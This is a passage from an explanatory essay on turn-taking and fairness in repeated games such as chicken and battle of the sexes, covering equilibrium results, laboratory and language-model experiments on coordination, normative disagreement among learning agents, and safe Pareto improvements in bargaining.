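Lau and Mui prove that in games such as Chicken B and battle of the sexes, at every discount factor, exactly one value of p makes the strategy an equilibrium. They also show that the two players can't use different probabilities in equilibrium. Their theorem assumes that T + S is greater than 2R. This excludes Chicken A, where patient drivers can both concede from the start and don't need separate roles.

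| δ = 0.9 | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of insisting in the mixed equilibrium of a single round | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Probability of insisting while randomising | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Expected rounds until the roles differ | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Average payoff, including the random start | 3.77 | 1.36 |
| Average payoff with a fair coin that both see | 4 | 1.5 |

The players insist less than they would in a single round because the one who concedes first gets the better role in the next round. They lose little by starting at random. In both games they do much better than they would in a single round with the best strategy that both could use, which yields 3.2 in chicken and 0.75 in battle of the sexes.

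Lau and Mui find that a more unequal split doesn't always delay the start of turn-taking in chicken, even if it makes the players more aggressive. The wait is shortest, at two rounds on average, when each player insists half the time. In one of their examples, where R is 90, P is 10, T + S is 200 and δ is 0.6, the split has only a small effect on the wait. With T = 133 and S = 67, the drivers concede too often and need 2.20 rounds on average. With 160 and 40 they need almost exactly 2, and with 180 and 20 they insist too often and need 2.03.

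The economist V. Bhaskar proposed a fairer schedule in 2000. After the first round in which the roles differ, the player who is behind takes the better role until their total discounted payoff is larger, and then the other player takes it. In Chicken B with δ = 0.9, if driver 1 takes the better role first, driver 2 takes it for the next two rounds, because the discounted second-round payoff is too small to close the gap. Driver 1 then takes it for one round, followed by driver 2. This schedule removes the advantage of going first, but the gain in efficiency is modest. In battle of the sexes, it would raise the average payoff by less than 0.01 at this discount factor. Lau and Mui suggest that the small gain and the schedule's complexity may be why people in experiments seldom follow such schedules.

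Patience matters more when conceding lowers a player's payoff in that round, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in chicken or battle of the sexes. In the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma, with (R, T, S, P) = (2, 10, 0, 1), players who take turns exploiting each other average about 5, but the player whose turn it is to cooperate would gain 1 in that round by defecting. Lau and Mui show that their strategy is an equilibrium in such games only if δ is greater than (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/9 here.

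### Where tit-for-tat gets stuck

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. The third step of Lau and Mui's strategy is the same copying rule, so tit-for-tat can keep turn-taking going but can't start it.

If both players open by conceding, they copy each other's concessions forever. In Chicken A this gives each player 3, a good result, but in Chicken B it gives them 3 instead of 4, and in battle of the sexes they never meet. If both open by insisting, two drivers crash in every round. The players alternate only if one opens by insisting and the other by conceding.

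The result also depends on what counts as copying. In battle of the sexes, a player could copy the concert the other attended. Two players who meet at Bach then return to Bach forever. If they go to different concerts, each goes next to the one the other attended, so they miss each other every time. Drivers in chicken could copy each other's choice of who goes first. After a crash, each adopts the other's proposal, so both swerve, and in the next round both insist on going first again.

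The table shows the long-run average payoffs. Where it gives two numbers, the larger goes to the player who insists.

| What players copy | First round | What follows | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding or insisting | Both concede | Both always concede | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Conceding or insisting | Both insist | Both always insist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conceding or insisting | One insists | They swap roles every round | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
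| Who goes first, or the concert | Both concede or both insist | They switch together every round | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Who goes first, or the concert | One insists | They keep the same roles | 4 and 1 | 7 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

In Chicken B, a driver who faces tit-for-tat can gain by breaking out of mutual concession. If she insists once and then copies the other driver's previous move, they take turns, and she averages (7 + δ)/(1 + δ), which is always more than 3. The other driver also gains if δ is greater than 1/2. In Chicken A, the same move benefits her only if δ is less than 1/2. Insisting looks like a defection in both games, but in Chicken B it may be an invitation to take turns. If both drivers insist in the same round, though, tit-for-tat makes them crash in every later round.

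Mistakes cause similar trouble. Suppose two drivers are alternating under tit-for-tat and the one who should concede insists by accident. Both have now insisted, so both keep insisting. Lau and Mui's players would instead return to randomising and usually be taking turns again within a few rounds.

### How often people alternate

When battle of the sexes is played only once, people do about as badly as they would in the mixed equilibrium. *Normative conflict and history dependence* reports that players in earlier single-round experiments failed to coordinate up to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in the mixed equilibrium when the payoffs are 2 and 1.

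When the game is repeated, pairs often either settle quickly on one player's favourite or learn to alternate every round. The same work lists three sets of laboratory experiments, published in 2013 and 2014, in which turn-taking consistently resolved the conflict and made play more efficient. Some pairs may not have learned to take turns, and a pair that always meets at Bach is also in equilibrium.

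The laboratory evidence for chicken comes mostly from games that resemble it. Lau and Mui review experiments on a shared resource, a public good that needs only one contributor, and a choice between traffic routes. In all three, many players failed to coordinate at first and took turns later, usually by switching every round. Gary Bornstein and colleagues, who ran the public-good experiment in 1997, called their game chicken, but Lau and Mui object that a player who contributes gets the same payoff whether or not the other does. In the notation used here, R equals S, so 2R is less than T + S and alternation yields a higher total payoff than mutual concession. The experiment is therefore better evidence about Chicken B than about Chicken A.

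Outside the laboratory, fishermen in Turkey rotate fishing spots. Lau and Mui describe a simple model in which two fishermen choose between a good spot and a bad one, and split the catch if they choose the same spot. If the bad spot is worth more than half as much as the good one, a fisherman who expects the other at the good spot does better to go to the bad one, as in chicken. If it is worth less than half as much, both prefer the good spot whatever the other does, and only patient fishermen can sustain a rotation.

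Simple simulated players can learn to alternate too. In *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, Browning and Colman (2004) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects successful strategies, combines them and adds random mutations. The populations evolved mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chicken, and alternation in battle of the sexes and the related game Leader. They suggest a mechanism by which alternation could evolve without insight or communication. Their result for chicken matches what patient drivers should do in Chicken A, but the payoffs in Chicken B would favour alternation.

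### Language models that do not take turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play ten rounds of battle of the sexes. When both players chose the same option, the one who favoured it got 10 and the other got 7. When they chose different options, both got nothing. The researchers labelled the options with neutral letters. One of the partners was a simple program that alternated between the options, starting with the model's favourite.

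GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round against this program, so their choices matched only half the time. It earned 50 points over ten rounds, when following the program would have earned 85. Repeating its favourite couldn't have forced a better deal, because the program's choices didn't depend on what GPT-4 did. A fixed schedule of alternation is an equilibrium even when both players know there are ten rounds, since each round is an equilibrium of the base game, although Akata and colleagues say that turn-taking is not a straightforward equilibrium.

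The failure persisted when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, the units of payoff and the cover story. When they varied the payoffs gradually, GPT-4 switched options once it preferred the other one, but it still didn't alternate.

GPT-4 could detect the pattern, however. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict a player's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round if it was playing and from the third if it was watching two others play. When they asked it to predict its partner's move and consider the possible outcomes before choosing its own, it began to alternate from the fifth round.

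The prompt also helped GPT-4 play with people. The researchers had 195 participants each play ten rounds of battle of the sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told participants that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played with GPT-4, either with the new prompt or without it. In battle of the sexes, participants who played with the prompted version coordinated more often and scored higher on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not differ significantly. No participants played each other, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with a human partner.

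*FAIRGAME* (2025) tested somewhat newer models in a repeated battle of the sexes. By the final rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Mistral Large was moderately misaligned and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. High coordination does not necessarily mean that the models took turns, because two models that always choose the same player's favourite also coordinate perfectly.

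A more recent experiment shows why switching actions every round isn't enough. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four small open-weight models in snowdrift, another name for chicken, with (R, T, S, P) = (3, 5, 1, 0). Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, without knowing when the game would end. Without messages, both players switched actions every round in 583 of 600 pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B and 526 of 599 for Granite 3.3 8B.

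In most of these pairs, both players made the same move each round instead of taking turns. They both conceded in one round and both insisted in the next in 88 per cent of the Qwen pairs that always switched, and in 80 per cent of the Granite pairs. This gives an average of 1.5 each, half of what they would get from taking turns or from always conceding. A driver who gave the best reply to the other's last move would also switch after a crash or a mutual concession. But that can't be the whole explanation, because both models also switched constantly in Harmony, a game where one action is better whatever the other player does.

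Lorè and colleagues also let the players exchange a non-binding message before each round. Averaged over the four models, this reduced switching in snowdrift by 52 percentage points. Across all the games they tested, pairs more often both chose the action that means conceding in snowdrift. The messages therefore seem to have helped mainly by making play steadier. In a game like Chicken B, though, players who both kept conceding would do worse than players who took turns.

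There appears to be no published test of whether the leading models of 2026 take turns in chicken or battle of the sexes. The failures of GPT-4 and of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are only weak evidence about the leading models.

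## When the players favour different cooperative outcomes

Two players can each submit a sound cooperative program and still fail to cooperate. In the unequal battle of the sexes, meeting at Bach gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 4 and 1, and meeting at Stravinsky gives them 1 and 2. Player 1 wants the largest total and submits a program that always targets Bach. Player 2 wants equal payoffs and submits one that targets the egalitarian lottery, which picks Bach one time in four. Each program holds the other player to the minimax payoff if their targets differ.

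Each program would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself. When the two programs play each other, each treats the other as a defector and uses its fallback. Player 1's program goes to Bach with probability 2/3 and player 2's with probability 1/5, so the players end up in the same place on only 40 per cent of evenings.

| Programs submitted | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 4 | 1 |
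| Both egalitarian | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| One of each | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Either player would have done better by submitting the other's program, but each would do better still if the other switched instead. Choosing between the programs is therefore another battle of the sexes. When two DUPOCs with opposite labels met, the players had given the actions different names, but here they agree on the names and the payoffs and disagree only about what is fair.

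### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem *normative disagreement*. It arises when players rank outcomes by different *welfare functions*, which measure how good an outcome is for the players together. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules are examples. In the symmetric battle of the sexes, no impartial welfare function ranks any outcome above a fair coin toss that both players see. In an asymmetric game, the functions can favour different outcomes. In the paper's example, meeting at Bach gives the players 4 and 1, while meeting at Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most, and a fair coin toss between them gives the largest product of expected payoffs.

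Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two learning methods from 2017 and 2018. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adjusts a player's policy while accounting for how the change will affect what the other player learns next. It has no explicit welfare function. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the other player, and switches to the second when the other player seems to defect. They ran this method with two welfare functions: the total payoff, and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

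The agents played four repeated games. Two were social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome: the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The other two were the asymmetric battle of the sexes and an asymmetric coin game, in which players can pick up some coins only together. Picking up these coins gives the largest total payoff but benefits one player more. Each player can also pick up certain coins alone.

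In the two social dilemmas, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. LOLA agents, which had no stated welfare function, had the same trouble in battle of the sexes because different training runs settled on different concerts.

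The remedy was to let an agent accept a set of welfare functions and start with one of them. If the other player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again at random from its set, and it punishes only what it still regards as defection. The table gives the scores for separately trained agents in the asymmetric coin game, where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result as measured by one of the two welfare functions.

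| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts total only | Player 2 accepts inequality-averse only | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement was disastrous only when the player who gained less from the shared coins cared about inequality and the other cared only about the total. This is probably because the first player sometimes takes a coin alone to even things out, and the second sees this as defection and punishes it. When the welfare functions are swapped, neither player does anything the other objects to. Most of the damage disappeared if either player was flexible.

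A flexible agent can also be exploited, because an agent that accepts either welfare function ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the policies for each welfare function form an equilibrium, and the players follow different welfare functions. Player 1 then can't get more than it would have if both players had followed player 2's welfare function. Otherwise, player 1 could gain by deviating when both follow that function, and those policies would not be an equilibrium. The same limit applies to player 2.

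In the unequal battle of the sexes above, the limits are 1.75 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. The two programs got 0.80 and 0.67, so they could do better without becoming exploitable.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a way to get along with people who have different ideas of fairness without giving anyone a reason to adopt a self-serving one. His *Ultimatum Game* applies this to an experiment in which a proposer offers a responder a split of $10. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder refuses.

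Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. Refusing every lower offer would leave both with nothing whenever the proposer's idea of fairness was even a cent different. Accepting every lower offer would encourage proposers to offer less. Yudkowsky's responder accepts low offers with a probability that leaves the proposer no gain. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so the probability must be below 5/6. For an offer of q dollars below 5, the suggested probability is

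(5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The responder accepts a $4 offer with a probability of about 83 per cent, so the proposer expects just under $5 and the responder about $3.33. The responder accepts a $1 offer with a probability of about 55 per cent, so the proposer expects $4.97. The small extra amount in the exponent makes the proposer's expected payoff fall slightly as the offer becomes less fair.

People are harsher than this. In one set of experimental results, responders accepted 96 per cent of $5 offers, 79 per cent of $4 offers and only 45 per cent of $3 offers. A proposer could therefore expect $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15 from these offers respectively. Yudkowsky points out that harshness can make sense if some responders are soft. A proposer who offered $3 would expect $4.90 from a responder who accepted it with probability 70 per cent. But if more than one in 14 responders accepted it with probability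 90 per cent and the rest with probability 70 per cent, offering $3 would earn more than $5 on average.

The same rule helps player 2 in the unequal battle of the sexes. If player 1's program insists on Bach, player 2's program could agree with probability p and otherwise use its fallback. Player 1 then averages 4p + 0.8(1 − p). If p is at most about 0.30, this is no more than the "fair" 1.75 that player 1 would get from the egalitarian lottery. At that probability, player 2 averages 0.77, compared with 0.67 from the fallback alone. Player 1 gains much more, rising from 0.80 to 1.75, but still has no reason to prefer insisting on Bach to the egalitarian lottery.

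This leaves player 2 short of the limit of 1. Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), describes another approach, agreeing on an outcome that is worse for both players than what either considers fair. The example is four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which constant cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. The first player thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. The first player shouldn't accept that split, because it would reward the second for a biased idea of fairness. But the first player can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, since the second then gets less than 12.

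In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the *other* player considers that player's fair share. In the unequal battle of the sexes, player 1 would get 1.75 and player 2 would get 1, which are the limits from the proof by Stastny and colleagues. The players can reach these payoffs with a shared lottery that sends them to Bach 36 per cent of the time, to Stravinsky 32 per cent and to different concerts otherwise.

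Under Armstrong's proposal, a player's own idea of fairness affects only the other player's payoff, so exaggerating it doesn't change their own. One commenter objected that a spiteful player could therefore hurt the other without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's version, exaggerating lowers the player's own payoff. That deters spite, but two honest players who disagree about what is fair get slightly less.

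Neither proposal determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes each player already has a view of what is fair, and no one has derived the acceptance rule from more basic principles of rational choice.

### Overlapping ideas of fairness

Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea into a general procedure, *nonexploited bargaining*. Each player has a *fair set* of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set.

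The fair sets might not overlap, so Garrabrant restricts them. Roughly, each player must have a reply they consider fair, whatever the others do, and these fair replies must not change abruptly as the others change their strategies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, then guarantees an overlap.

In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. Each thinks a fair outcome would give them 1.1 and the other player 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, that player wants the other's 0.8 reduced by 0.1 for every unit of the shortfall. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77. Without this reduction, each would get 0.8, as under Armstrong's proposal.

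In chicken, the procedure can work without a cooperate label. Suppose each driver considers an outcome fair if the other driver doesn't get more, which is the case whenever they concede no more often than the other driver. The two sets of fair outcomes overlap where both drivers concede with the same probability, and the best point in the overlap is the best common strategy from the section on symmetric reasoning. The same is true for two concert-goers with this idea of fairness.

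Like DUPOC, a driver with this idea of fairness crashes into one who always insists. Comparing the drivers' payoffs again requires a common scale. Another problem arises if one driver considers any outcome fair as long as they concede. The overlap then contains many outcomes that favour different drivers, and the procedure picks among them arbitrarily. Garrabrant shows this with a player who always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

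### Making the conflict less harmful

Players who can't agree on what is fair may still agree to make their conflict less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how a game is played so that every result is at least as good for both players as it would have been, without settling who concedes. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld developed an early version of this idea in unpublished work in 2016.

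*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert or refrain. If both demand it with armies, they go to war. This is a game of chicken with (R, T, S, P) = (1, 2, 0, −3), where refraining is conceding and demanding is insisting.

The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and make any demands in person. If both then demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1. But the countries also tell their representatives to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3.

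| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs in the original game | Payoffs the representatives act on in the new game | Countries' payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only one demands | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whatever they choose, neither country is worse off, and both are better off whenever there would have been a war. In the mixed equilibrium, each representative makes a demand one time in four, so war would break out one time in 16. Replacing war with the harmless clash raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The gain is larger where crashes are common. If the drivers in Chicken B could replace a crash with a clash worth 1 to each, their average in the mixed equilibrium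 would rise from 1.4 to 2.04.

If the representatives knew that a clash was worth 1, rather than the false value of −3, both would always make demands. A country that would have won the desert and got 2 would then get only 1, so the change would no longer be safe.

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't assume that the representatives play an equilibrium, or that the countries can estimate how likely a war is. They do need two assumptions about the representatives:

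- The representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions from the game doesn't change what they do.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

The countries must also be able to bind their representatives, and each instruction must depend on the other country giving a matching one. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. It would gain 5 and the neighbour would lose 5.

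The assumption about names may not hold here, because people often coordinate using names and other details that don't affect the payoffs. A representative might be more willing to make a demand in person than to send an army, even if the payoffs are the same. The new game could then lead to clashes where the old one would have led to a concession. A country that knows in advance that clashes will be harmless also has a reason to appoint a more stubborn representative.

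### How much players can secure without agreeing

A game may have several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may favour different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. For example, one country might want the harmless clash to end in an even split, while the other might prefer a lottery weighted by military strength.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) offer a partial solution. They assume only that each player submits the program that seems best given their beliefs about the other, not that the players reach an equilibrium. Even programs that read each other can then miscoordinate. If each player expects the other to submit a program that makes demands but gives in to an opponent that never yields, both submit programs that never yield, and the players fail to meet.

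In their solution, a player adds a *renegotiation* step to the original program. If both programs have this step and would otherwise reach an inefficient outcome, each outputs a set of better outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs play an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they play their original actions. One program's set may depend on the other's.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no player has a reason to refuse the *Pareto meet minimum*, which gives each player their lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. This is 1 for each player in both versions of chicken and battle of the sexes.

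For example, suppose the drivers in chicken would otherwise crash. Driver 1 can also accept outcomes that give driver 2 exactly 1 and driver 1 at least 1. Driver 2 gets 1 in driver 1's favourite outcome anyway, so accepting these outcomes doesn't reward driver 2 for bargaining harder. Driver 2 can do the same with the roles reversed. The two sets of outcomes overlap where each driver gets 1.

A driver can also secure 1 by always conceding, but this gives up any chance of 4 or 7. Renegotiation gives both drivers at least 1 while they keep trying for more. In battle of the sexes, the guarantee of 1 is better than the minimax payoff of 2/3.

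The main assumption is that the other player won't respond to the extra acceptable outcomes by bargaining in a way that hurts the player who added them. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this mild, because the additions give the other player no incentive to do this, but they leave open which plausible conditions would violate it. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, also require that the players know each other's payoffs, commit simultaneously and can verify each other's commitments. The players must also not treat their own choices as strong evidence of each other's, which rules out superrational reasoning.

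This guarantee can't be raised in general. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players whose beliefs satisfy the paper's assumptions can still get only the guaranteed minimum. In Chicken B, that minimum is 1 each, while a fair coin toss would give them 4 each on average.

### Whether a definition should choose the outcome

Stastny and colleagues give a reason to define cooperation partly by which equilibrium the players choose. They imagine a battle of the sexes in which one meeting place gives the players 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, but the second has a much smaller total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less. No impartial welfare function ranks it above the first, and they call it uncooperative. On this view, a player who insists on the second meeting place is failing to cooperate.

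Oesterheld and Conitzer note that there is no widely accepted procedure for choosing an action when a game has several equilibria, and they designed safe Pareto improvements to work without one. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) call the problem of choosing an equilibrium unsolved and arguably unsolvable. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who chooses which game others will play. If each game has several equilibria, it is unclear which game is better, so the paper compares games using assumptions about how their outcomes correspond.

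Macé and colleagues argue that even very capable agents could make incompatible demands, because they might start from different beliefs or take different shortcuts in their reasoning. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles they should use to choose an equilibrium. This might settle many disagreements, but the agents could still disagree about how to weigh the principles.

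Both sides are partly right. A definition can exclude outcomes that no impartial standard supports, recommend a fair coin in a symmetric game, and pick a single outcome in the unequal battle of the sexes, as each bargaining rule does. But player 2 can understand the utilitarian definition and still reject it, because it always sends both players to Bach. A better definition might persuade player 2, but both players would still have to choose to adopt the same one.
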